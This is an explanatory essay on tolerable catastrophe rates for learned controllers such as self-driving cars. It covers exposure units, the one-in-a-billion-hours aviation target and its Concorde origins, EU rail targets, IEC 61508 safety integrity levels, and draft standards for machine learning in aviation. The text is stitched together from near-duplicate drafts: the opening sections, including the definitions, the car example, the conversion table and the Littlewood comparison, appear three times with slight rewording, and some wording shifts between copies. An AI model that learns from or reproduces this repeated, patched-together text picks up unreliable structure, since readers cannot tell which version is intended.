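# Tolerable catastrophe rates in learned control and how to demonstrate them

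## What is a catastrophe rate, and what is it counted per?

A learned controller is a program that operates a machine and whose behaviour comes from data or from trial and error. Older control software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Learned controllers now drive cars through city traffic and move robot arms, and sometimes they fail badly enough to kill someone. Nobody can promise that this will never happen, so engineers and regulators set a maximum tolerable rate of catastrophe and look for evidence that the machine stays below it. Aviation and rail worked this way long before machine learning, but the evidence is harder to get for a learned controller because it has no hand-written rules for an inspector to check.

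"Catastrophe" has a fairly loose meaning here. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses it for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error, a crashed robotic vehicle or a society-wide disaster. In practice it means an outcome so bad that designers limit how often it can happen and refuse to trade it against speed or comfort.

### One car, ten decisions a second

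Suppose a car's controller receives camera images ten times a second and each time chooses a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. The controller's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Ten decisions a second is realistic, since in road tests *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a learned driving controller from Nvidia, took 99 milliseconds to compute a planned path from its input. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works by trial and error, usually count in episodes. An episode is one complete run of a task. In this example, an episode is 100 seconds of driving, or 1,000 decisions, and the catastrophe is a fatal crash.

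A catastrophe rate is a number of catastrophes divided by an amount of exposure, and the exposure unit can be an hour, a mile, an episode or a single decision. Converting between them takes one formula. If each of n units carries a chance p of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = np − n(n − 1)p²/2 + …

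When np is far below 1, the first term is much larger than the rest, so the result is about np. Small rates can therefore be converted by multiplying or dividing by n.

An hour contains 36,000 decisions, or 36 episodes. The table converts two rates, an aviation target of one in a billion per hour and a failure rate of 1% per episode, which would be considered good in many research papers. The row for miles assumes a speed of 30 mph.

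| Counted per | Units in an hour | One in a billion per hour | 1% per 100-second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 36,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Episode | 36 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 |
| Mile at 30 mph | 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.012 |
| Hour | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.36 |

The two columns differ by a factor of 360 million. The bottom right figure, 0.36, is also large enough to make the approximation inaccurate. It is the average number of failures in an hour, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30%, because some hours contain two or more.

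Some equipment acts only on demand, so it has no natural hourly failure rate. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) compares the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand, with aircraft flight control, which was allowed one failure in a billion hours. If the reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, its requirement is equivalent to about one failure in nine million hours. That makes the flight control requirement about 100 times stricter, although the two original figures differ by a factor of a million. The failure rate of an automatic emergency brake would need the same conversion.

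### How each unit misleads

Counting catastrophes per hour makes slow driving look safer than it is. Suppose a ten-mile trip carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash at any speed. At 20 mph the trip takes half an hour, so the rate is two fatal crashes per million hours. At 10 mph it takes an hour and the rate halves, although the passenger's risk on the trip is the same. A developer could therefore meet an hourly target by making the car drive slowly, or by counting hours spent stopped at the kerb.

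Rates per mile have the opposite fault. Morris (2015), in *Motor Vehicle Occupant Fatality Risk Based on Person-Time Exposed*, points out that distance is speed multiplied by time, so dividing by distance also divides by speed. A car at 100 mph therefore looks worse per mile than one at 50 mph only if its hourly risk is more than twice as high. Morris calls this an absurdity and recommends time as the denominator. It seems less absurd to me for a taxi than for a study of drivers' habits, because a passenger who has to get across town needs to cover a set distance.

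## What is a catastrophe rate, and what is it counted per?

A learned controller is a program that operates a machine and whose behaviour comes from data or trial and error. Learned controllers now drive cars through city traffic and move robot arms, and sometimes they fail badly enough to kill someone. Nobody can promise that this will never happen, so engineers and regulators set a maximum tolerable rate of catastrophe and look for evidence that the machine stays below it. Aviation and rail worked this way long before machine learning. The evidence is harder to get for a learned controller because, unlike older control software, it has no hand-written rules for an inspector to check.

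"Catastrophe" is a fairly loose term here. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses it for any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle to a society-wide disaster. In practice, it means an outcome so bad that designers limit how often it can happen and refuse to trade it off against speed or comfort.

### One car, ten decisions a second

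A car's controller might receive camera images ten times a second and each time choose a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. This rate is realistic, since Nvidia's learned driving controller *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) took 99 milliseconds to compute a planned path from its input in road tests. The rule a controller uses to choose an action from an observation is called its policy. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works by trial and error, usually count in episodes, which are complete runs of a task. In this example, an episode is 100 seconds of driving, or 1,000 decisions, and the catastrophe is a fatal crash.

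A catastrophe rate is a number of catastrophes divided by an amount of exposure, and the exposure unit can be an hour, a mile, an episode or a single decision. Converting between them takes one formula. If each of n units carries a chance p of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of a catastrophe somewhere along the way is

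1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = np − n(n − 1)p²/2 + …

When np is far below 1, the first term is much larger than the rest, so the result is about np and you can convert rates simply by multiplying or dividing.

An hour contains 36,000 decisions, or 36 episodes. The table converts an aviation target of one catastrophe in a billion hours and a failure rate of 1% per episode, which is about one failure every 2.8 hours. The row for miles uses a speed of 30 mph.

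| Counted per | Units in an hour | One in a billion hours | 1% per 100-second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 36,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Episode | 36 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 |
| Mile at 30 mph | 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.012 |
| Hour | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.36 |

The last two columns differ by a factor of 360 million. The bottom right figure, 0.36, is the average number of failures in an hour, and it is too large to closely approximate the chance of at least one. That chance is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30%, which is lower because some hours contain two or more failures.

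Some equipment has no natural hourly failure rate because it acts only on demand. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the example of the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, and compares its requirement of one failure in a thousand demands with one failure in a billion hours for aircraft flight control. If the reactor needs protecting once a year, one failure in a thousand demands is about one in nine million hours. The flight control figure is then stricter by a factor of about 100, not the million obtained by comparing the raw numbers. An automatic emergency brake would need the same conversion.

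### How each unit misleads

Counting crashes per hour makes slow driving look safer even when the risk per trip is the same. Suppose a ten-mile trip has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash at any speed. At 20 mph the trip takes half an hour, so the rate is two fatal crashes per million hours. At 10 mph it takes an hour, so the rate is one per million hours. A developer could therefore meet an hourly target without making trips any safer, either by making the car drive more slowly or by counting hours when it is stopped at the kerb.

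Rates per mile have the opposite fault. Morris (2015), in *Motor Vehicle Occupant Fatality Risk Based on Person-Time Exposed*, points out that distance is speed multiplied by time, so dividing by distance also divides by speed. A car at 100 mph therefore looks safer per mile than one at 50 mph if its hourly risk is less than twice as high. Morris calls this an absurdity and recommends time as the denominator. A per-mile rate makes more sense for a taxi, because its passengers are paying to travel a distance.

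The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. The European Transport Safety Council's *Transport Safety Performance in the EU* (2003) put air travel at 0.035 deaths per 100 million passenger-kilometres and ferries at 0.25, which makes ferries look about seven times as dangerous. Per 100 million passenger-hours, the figures were 16 for air travel and 8 for ferries, so air travel looks twice as dangerous. The difference in speed accounts for the whole reversal. Dividing each hourly figure by the figure per kilometre gives implied speeds of about 460 km/h for planes and 32 km/h for ferries.

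Miles also differ in difficulty. If a controller crashes once per million miles on motorways and ten times per million in cities, a fleet that splits its miles evenly between the two has 5.5 crashes per million, while a fleet with the same software that drives 90% of its miles on motorways has 1.9. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats dividing by miles as only a first step, because a fair comparison also has to match geography, road type and operating conditions.

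Any average has this weakness, including the one used in aviation. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US regulator's guidance on airliner systems, defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of failures predicted over the life of every aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours they will fly. In practice, analysts divide the probability of failure on one typical flight by the flight's length. A fault that can occur only on landing, and does so once in 100 million landings, therefore has an average probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour on one-hour flights and 10⁻⁹ on ten-hour flights.

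A rate counted per episode leaves out how long the episode lasts. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers by letting copies of one policy share the road, again at ten decisions a second. On 10,000 unseen traffic scenes, 99.8% of the drivers reached their goal, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Each scene lasts at most nine seconds. At 400 nine-second scenes to the hour, 0.44% per scene is about 1.8 collisions per hour of driving, or one every 23 km at an assumed 40 km/h. For human drivers, they cite one police-reported crash per 800,000 km across the United States and one crash of any kind per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

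## What is a catastrophe rate, and what is it counted per?

A learned controller is a program that operates a machine and whose behaviour comes from data or from trial and error. Learned controllers now drive cars through city traffic and move robot arms, and sometimes they fail badly enough to kill someone. Nobody can promise that this will never happen, so engineers and regulators set a maximum tolerable rate of catastrophe and then look for evidence that the machine stays below it. Aviation and rail worked this way long before machine learning. The evidence is harder to get for a learned controller because, unlike older control software, it has no hand-written rules for an inspector to check.

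"Catastrophe" is used fairly loosely here. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use it for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error, a crashed robotic vehicle, or a society-scale disaster. In practice, it means an outcome so bad that designers bound its frequency and refuse to trade it against speed or comfort.

### One car, ten decisions a second

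In our example, a car's controller receives camera images ten times a second and each time picks a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. The controller's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Ten decisions a second is realistic, since in road tests *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a learned driving controller from the chipmaker Nvidia, took 99 milliseconds to get from input to planned path. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works by trial and error, usually count in episodes, which are complete runs of a task from start to end. Here, an episode is 100 seconds of driving, or 1,000 decisions, and a catastrophe is a fatal crash.

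A catastrophe rate is a number of catastrophes divided by an amount of exposure, and the exposure unit can be an hour, a mile, an episode or a single decision. Converting between them takes one formula. If each of n units carries a chance p of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of a catastrophe somewhere along the way is

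1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = np − n(n − 1)p²/2 + …

When np is far below 1, the first term is much larger than the rest, so the answer is about np. We can then convert between rates by multiplying or dividing by n.

An hour contains 36,000 decisions, or 36 episodes. The table converts an aviation target of one catastrophe in a billion hours and a failure rate of 1% per episode, which is about one failure every 2.8 hours. The row for miles is based on a speed of 30 mph.

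| Counted per | Units in an hour | One in a billion hours | 1% per 100-second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 36,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Episode | 36 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 |
| Mile at 30 mph | 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.012 |
| Hour | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.36 |

The last two columns differ by a factor of 360 million. The bottom right figure, 0.36, is too large for the approximation to be accurate. It is the average number of failures in an hour, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30%, because some hours contain two or more.

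Some equipment acts only when it is called on, so its failures are more naturally counted per demand than per hour. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, compares the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, with a requirement of one failure in a thousand demands, to aircraft flight control, at one failure in a billion hours. If the reactor needs protecting once a year, its requirement is equivalent to about one failure in nine million hours. That is about 100 times the flight control rate, although the original figures differ by a factor of a million. Converting an automatic emergency brake's failure rate per demand to an hourly rate would likewise require knowing how often the brake is needed.

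### How each unit misleads

Counting crashes per hour makes slow driving look safer than it is. Suppose a ten-mile trip across town carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash at any speed. At 20 mph the trip takes half an hour, so the rate is two fatal crashes per million hours. At 10 mph it takes an hour and the rate halves, although the passenger's risk on the trip is the same. A developer could therefore meet an hourly target by making the car drive slowly, or by counting hours spent parked at the kerb.

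Rates per mile have the opposite fault. Morris (2015), in *Motor Vehicle Occupant Fatality Risk Based on Person-Time Exposed*, points out that distance is speed multiplied by time, so dividing by distance also divides by speed. A car at 100 mph therefore has a lower risk per mile than a car at 50 mph unless its risk per hour is at least twice as high. Morris calls this an absurdity and recommends time as the denominator. Measuring risk per mile is less absurd for a taxi, because its passengers pay to travel a given distance.

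The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. The European Transport Safety Council's *Transport Safety Performance in the EU* (2003) gives 0.035 deaths per 100 million passenger-kilometres for air travel and 0.25 for ferries, which makes ferries about seven times as dangerous by that measure. Per 100 million passenger-hours, the figures are 16 for air travel and 8 for ferries, so air travel is twice as dangerous. The difference in speed accounts for the whole reversal. Dividing each hourly figure by the matching per-kilometre figure gives implied speeds of about 460 km/h for planes and 32 km/h for ferries.

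Miles also differ in difficulty. If a controller crashes once per million miles on motorways and ten times per million in cities, a fleet that splits its miles evenly has 5.5 crashes per million. A fleet with the same software that drives 90% of its miles on motorways has 1.9. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats dividing by miles as only a first step, because a fair comparison also has to match geography, road type and operating conditions.

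Any average has this weakness, including aviation's. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US regulator's guidance on airliner systems, defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of failures predicted over the lives of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours they will fly. In practice, analysts take the probability for one typical flight and divide it by the flight's length in hours. A fault that can occur only on landing, once in 100 million landings, therefore has an average probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour on one-hour flights and 10⁻⁹ on ten-hour flights.

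A catastrophe rate per episode is hard to interpret unless the episode's length is given. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained simulated drivers by letting copies of one policy share the road, again at ten decisions a second. On 10,000 unseen traffic scenes, an average of 99.8% of the drivers reached their goal, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Each scene lasts about nine seconds, so an hour of driving equals 400 scenes, and 0.44% per scene is roughly 1.8 collisions per hour, or one every 23 km at an assumed 40 km/h. Cornelisse and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for human drivers across the United States, and as many as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. A rate per distance needs no such conversion. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites more than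 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road for a policy trained in the Gigaflow simulator.

Percentages of time can make a system look even better. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), an early experiment in learned steering, measured "autonomy" by counting six seconds as non-autonomous each time a human would have had to take over. A car that needs one takeover a minute, or ten in ten minutes, is therefore rated 90% autonomous.

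Single decisions raise a different problem, because they are not independent. Littlewood notes that a program which has failed on a particular input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault, and two camera images a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same input. Bad decisions therefore come in runs. Suppose there are 1,000 episodes of 1,000 decisions each, and one episode goes wrong through 50 bad decisions in a row. The share of bad decisions is 50 in a million. With that share as p, the formula predicts that 4.9% of episodes fail, but only 0.1% do. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) avoids this error by reporting both the fraction of decisions that break a safety condition and the fraction of whole trajectories in which any decision does.

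The formula still holds if p means the chance of a first failure. Plaut and colleagues multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, given none before. This is the chain rule of probability, which doesn't require independence. In the imaginary test, first bad decisions came about once per million decisions, which gives the correct 0.1% per episode. The cruder sum np needs even fewer assumptions, because adding up the chances of several events never understates the chance that at least one occurs. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring AI risk over time, applies this sum in reverse. It divides a total allowed failure probability evenly over three risk components and T future steps, so each component gets 1/(3T) of the total at each step.

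### Fleets and years

El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis cover 50 million driverless miles every quarter. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is 10 million hours a year. Over those hours, a controller with one catastrophe per million hours would cause ten a year, and one that met the one-in-a-billion figure would cause one in a century. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports a plan to grow from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027. If the hourly catastrophe rates and the hours per car stayed the same, the first controller would cause fifty catastrophes a year and the second would cause one every twenty years.

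Rates and totals can also move in opposite directions, as they did for automated vehicles in the United States between 2024 and 2025. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 537 reported incidents with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The incident counts come from federal crash reports. The mileage is less certain because it was compiled from industry announcements, but it would have to be badly wrong for the rate to have risen.

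The chance of an accident adds up over years of driving one car, just as it adds up across a fleet in a single year. In the simulations of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), a driving policy with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ in hazardous situations had a more than 3% chance of an accident within 9,100 hours, which is 25 years at an hour a day. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, the chance stayed well below 1%.

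Even a controller that keeps improving can be unsafe in the long run. Suppose its chance of catastrophe at step t is 1/t, starting from the second step. After a million steps, the average risk per step is down to about 13 in a million, but the chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × …, or one in a million. If the risk falls as 1/t² instead, the chance of survival never drops below one half. Standard theory of online learning, in which a program learns while it acts, requires only that the average loss per step go to zero. Plaut and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the controller's total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with a mentor it can consult, go to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same requirement.

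### One passenger, or a whole country

If 100 million cars each carried one person for an hour a day, at one fatal crash per billion hours, each passenger would run a risk of about one in 2.7 million a year, which hardly anyone would notice. The country would still have 36 or 37 fatal crashes a year, all traceable to the same piece of software. Today's roads are much more dangerous by both measures. ETSC's *A two-speed Europe on road safety* (2026) gives an EU average of 43 road deaths per million inhabitants, or about one person in 23,000. UKROEd's *European report highlights need for urgent action to save lives* gives a total of around 19,500 deaths for 2025.

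Someone deciding whether to get into a car needs to know the risk of the trip. A regulator also needs to know the total number of deaths, which a rate per mile does not give. Frank Haight, a founding editor of two transport research journals, wrote in 1985 that deaths per distance are irrelevant to public health, much as lung cancer per cigarette would be (quoted in the League of American Bicyclists' *The Case for Making the Best of Limited Safety Data*). If a country halves its deaths per mile but doubles its miles, as many people die as before. Littlewood likewise starts from what society will accept, usually as regulators judge it. If that were one catastrophe a year, a fleet driving 10 million hours a year could have a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, but a fleet five times as large could have a rate of only 2 × 10⁻⁸, because a fixed hourly rate allows more catastrophes as the fleet grows.

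### The target rate and the confidence error

The target rate, p*, is the highest catastrophe rate a regulator accepts. How confident we can be that a car meets p* is a separate matter. The confidence error, α, is the chance that a test passes a system that misses its target, so 95% confidence means α = 0.05. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, separates the two in tables that pair each acceptable failure rate with both 95% and 99% confidence. Moving from 95% to 99% requires a longer test but doesn't change how dangerous the car is.

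Ladkin also interprets 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the system meets its target. This common reading is slightly wrong, because α is the chance that the test passes a system that just misses the target. If a hundred developers each submit such a car, about five cars will pass, and none of those five will meet the target.

The literature uses δ for both quantities, which adds to the confusion. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), δ is a target rate that the probability of a breakdown must stay below, and *CENTRY* uses δ for its total allowed failure probability. In learning theory, δ more often appears in the phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ", where it is the chance that the guarantee itself fails. A δ of 0.05 may therefore mean that a car is allowed to crash in up to one episode in twenty, or that a much lower limit on its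 crash rate holds with 95% confidence.

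## Where does the target of one failure per billion hours come from?

The figure of one catastrophe per billion flight hours goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. The FAA retells the history in an appendix to AC 25.1309-1B, its 2024 circular on airliner systems. British regulators started from the accident rate of the day, which they put at about one severe accident per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that 10% of those accidents came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems, so all such hazards together got a limit of

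10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

Checking an aircraft against that limit meant finding every catastrophic system failure and adding up the probabilities, which proved impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe in at most 100 ways, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Engineers call each of these ways a failure condition. For example, losing all the cockpit displays while flying in cloud is one failure condition, whichever parts caused it. The limit of one failure per billion hours therefore applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft at its overall limit would have a catastrophe caused by its systems once every ten million hours.

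Nobody counted the 100 conditions. If an aircraft had 300, each exactly at its limit, the total would be three times what the regulators intended. But many conditions will be well below their limits, so the total could also be lower than 10⁻⁷.

Vincent (2021), writing for the International Federation of Airworthiness in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, gives a different history. It starts from roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. The same 10% share gives four per ten million hours, which the regulators then cut to one per ten million because they wanted new aircraft to be safer. In Vincent's account, the target therefore required a fourfold improvement in the rate of system failures, whereas in the FAA's it only held them to their existing rate. Both accounts arrive at 10⁻⁹ even though their starting points differ by a factor of four,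 so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

### The severity ladder

The FAA adopted the British figures in 1982 and has kept them since. The allowed failure rate falls by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 10⁻³ |
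| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

Manufacturers don't have to calculate anything for minor failures. For catastrophic ones, "extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur even once in the combined lives of all aircraft of that type. Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours. A condition at the limit of one failure per billion hours then has about a 6% chance of ever occurring. A hundred such conditions would cause about six catastrophes in total.

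These limits apply to the average probability per flight hour defined above. The FAA makes an exception for faults that matter in only one phase of flight. For these, the manufacturer divides the probability per flight by one hour instead of by the flight's length. The landing fault from the earlier example, at one failure in 100 million landings, therefore counts as 10⁻⁸ per hour even on a ten-hour flight, and fails to meet the catastrophic limit. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, an unsigned critique on a personal website, opposes this exception on the grounds that dividing by flight length is meant to treat short-haul and long-haul aircraft equally. European guidance has no such exception.

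### Why meeting the number is not enough

The Concorde standard gave no number for individual catastrophic failure conditions, because its first principle was that no single failure should cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure was. The FAA still applies this principle alongside the numerical target. A catastrophic condition therefore normally requires at least two failures, and analysts multiply the probabilities of those failures, which is valid only if they are independent.

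One of the FAA's worked examples combines two faults on a 2.5-hour flight. The first has a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which gives a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ during the flight. The second has a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but it is latent, meaning that nobody notices it when it happens. Mechanics check for it only every 1,000 hours, and by then its probability has reached 4 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 10⁻⁹ chance per flight of having both faults, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is less than half the limit.

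The design still fails because extra limits apply when a catastrophe needs only two faults and one can stay hidden for more than one flight. The hidden fault's probability may not exceed one in 1,000, and the visible faults that could complete the catastrophe must have a combined rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour or less. Without these limits, a manufacturer could let some aircraft fly for months one failure away from disaster, as long as the fleet's average rate was low enough.

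MathPages gives an example of how much the inspection interval matters. Suppose a hidden fault arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If mechanics find it after ten flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights with the fault. If they check only every 10,000 flights, the same seven faults lead to 70,000 such flights.

### The same figure on the railways

European rail law also sets a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) applies it to any function whose failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, which typically affects many people and kills more than one. If the failure could lead directly to a "critical" accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the target is 10⁻⁷. "Directly" means that nothing else has to fail first. If something outside the system could still prevent the accident,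 the developer may use a looser target after showing that the result is equally safe.

A crash that kills one car passenger would probably be subject to the 10⁻⁷ limit on either the aviation or the rail scale. Applying 10⁻⁹ to automated driving means using a figure meant for accidents with several deaths.

Under the rail targets, developers don't have to reduce the risk further once they have demonstrated the relevant rate and met the accompanying conditions on design and installation. The targets exist mainly to let one country accept equipment that another has already assessed. A country may demand a stricter target only through a formally notified national rule, and only to maintain its existing level of safety.

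The targets are for electrical and electronic systems. The Commission rules them out for purely mechanical equipment and as overall targets for a country's railway. *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems* (Jovicic, 2017), written for the EU's rail agency, gives wheel axles as an example of excluded equipment and explains that railways are too complex and varied for a single criterion covering every source of risk. Rail therefore has no equivalent of the 10⁻⁷ total from which the Concorde regulators worked down.

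### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. It has one scale for functions that run continuously or are needed often, and another for functions that are rarely needed.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
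| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The Sizewell B requirement of one failure in a thousand demands is at the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Jovicic notes that in European rail signalling, SIL 4 corresponds to a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and SIL 2 to 10⁻⁷.

Each level also determines which methods developers must use. SIL 4 requires the most demanding methods for design, checking and quality control. "SIL 4 software" therefore means software developed using these methods, not software whose failure rate has been measured.

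### What the number leaves out

Rail engineers distinguish random failures from systematic failures. Random failures happen when electronic parts break at unpredictable moments, and a manufacturer with thousands of parts in service can estimate how often they break. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic. They happen because somebody made a mistake in the specification, the design or the code, and they happen again whenever the same circumstances return.

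The quantitative rail targets cover only random failures. Jovicic quotes the signalling standard's reason: "it is not possible to assess systematic failure integrity by quantitative methods". Developers have to control systematic failures through a process as strict as the target, and Jovicic considers this at least as important as controlling random failures.

The equivalent process in aviation is development assurance. The FAA defines it as all the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Exhaustive testing can provide that confidence for a simple device, but a complex system has too many possible states to test, and sometimes nobody can list them all. Its developers therefore have to show that the requirements are complete and correct, that the design meets them, and that a fault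 in one part won't spread to others. The required rigor depends on how severe a failure would be. The industry's software standard, DO-178, has five levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe down to E for software with no effect on safety.

The calculation also leaves out pilot errors, because the FAA doesn't think anyone can usefully put a probability on them. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response doesn't overload the crew, analysts may assume that the crew responds correctly.

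A billion hours is about 114,000 years, far too long for a test. A claim that a flight-control failure has a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore rests mostly on calculation. Analysts combine the failure rates of individual parts and rely on development assurance for the software.

### Is the precision real?

A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour implies more precise knowledge of failure rates than anyone has, and the FAA concedes much of this. It accepts that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, and it lets a calculated probability of up to 3 × 10⁻⁹ count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. It also generally doesn't accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophe is extremely improbable, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ doesn't make a design acceptable if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

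A safety assessment depends on assumptions about how often parts fail and how people use the aircraft. Vincent found no systematic process for checking that those assumptions hold throughout an aircraft's life, although investigators may reopen an assessment after an accident. Modern aircraft produce enough operating data to check them continuously, and Vincent wants manufacturers to do so.

The arithmetic is also in dispute. MathPages argues that nobody can carry out the 2024 circular's formula for latent faults as printed, because it doesn't specify which flight one of its terms refers to. This would matter more if the circular were the only accepted way of showing compliance, but manufacturers can propose another calculation.

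The FAA has left the numbers unchanged since Concorde because, it says, experience in service has shown that the resulting level of system safety is acceptable. It gives no statistics in that passage, and it credits the whole approach, including fail-safe design and engineering judgment, rather than the numbers alone.

The record can support only part of the claim. If a world fleet flew 50 million hours a year, system failures at a total rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would cause about five catastrophes a year, so a much higher total would soon show up. A single failure condition at 10⁻⁹ per hour would cause one catastrophe every 20 years. If its true rate were five times too high, it would cause one every four years, and investigators could take decades to notice the pattern.

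The record has also exposed weaknesses. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that accompanied the circular, the FAA says that failures in aircraft systems have caused accidents, some partly because design standards did too little about hidden faults. The FAA responded with the limits on hidden faults described above. The rule also responds to a recommendation from US accident investigators that manufacturers justify the assumptions and data behind their safety assessments of new technology. Overall, the record is decent evidence that aviation's combination of rules works, but it only weakly supports any particular 10⁻⁹ figure.

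### Where machine learning fits

A learned controller's mistakes are mostly systematic failures, since they come from its training and not from broken parts. Hardware calculations don't cover these mistakes, so development assurance has to address them, and it was designed for people who write requirements and then write code to meet them.

SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), set out what a new standard would need. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation on the draft standard, summarises the difficulty. Engineers can trace ordinary source code back to the requirement it serves, but they cannot trace the internal design of a learned model this way, because a machine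 produced it from data and people cannot directly understand it.

The draft presented in August 2025 handles this mainly by excluding the dangerous cases. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and then stop learning. It also excludes any use that needs more than assurance level C, the level for "major" failures, so developers cannot use the standard if the ordinary hazard analysis finds that a model's failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. A model trained by reinforcement learning to fly an airliner would be excluded because of both its training method and the consequences of its failure.

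Within those bounds, the committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", so a model would presumably count as correct, even though it always makes some errors, if it stayed within an error level that its developers had justified beforehand. That would bring measured failure rates into a part of aviation safety that has not used them so far, although only for failures much less serious than a crash.

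The committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due by the end of June 2027.

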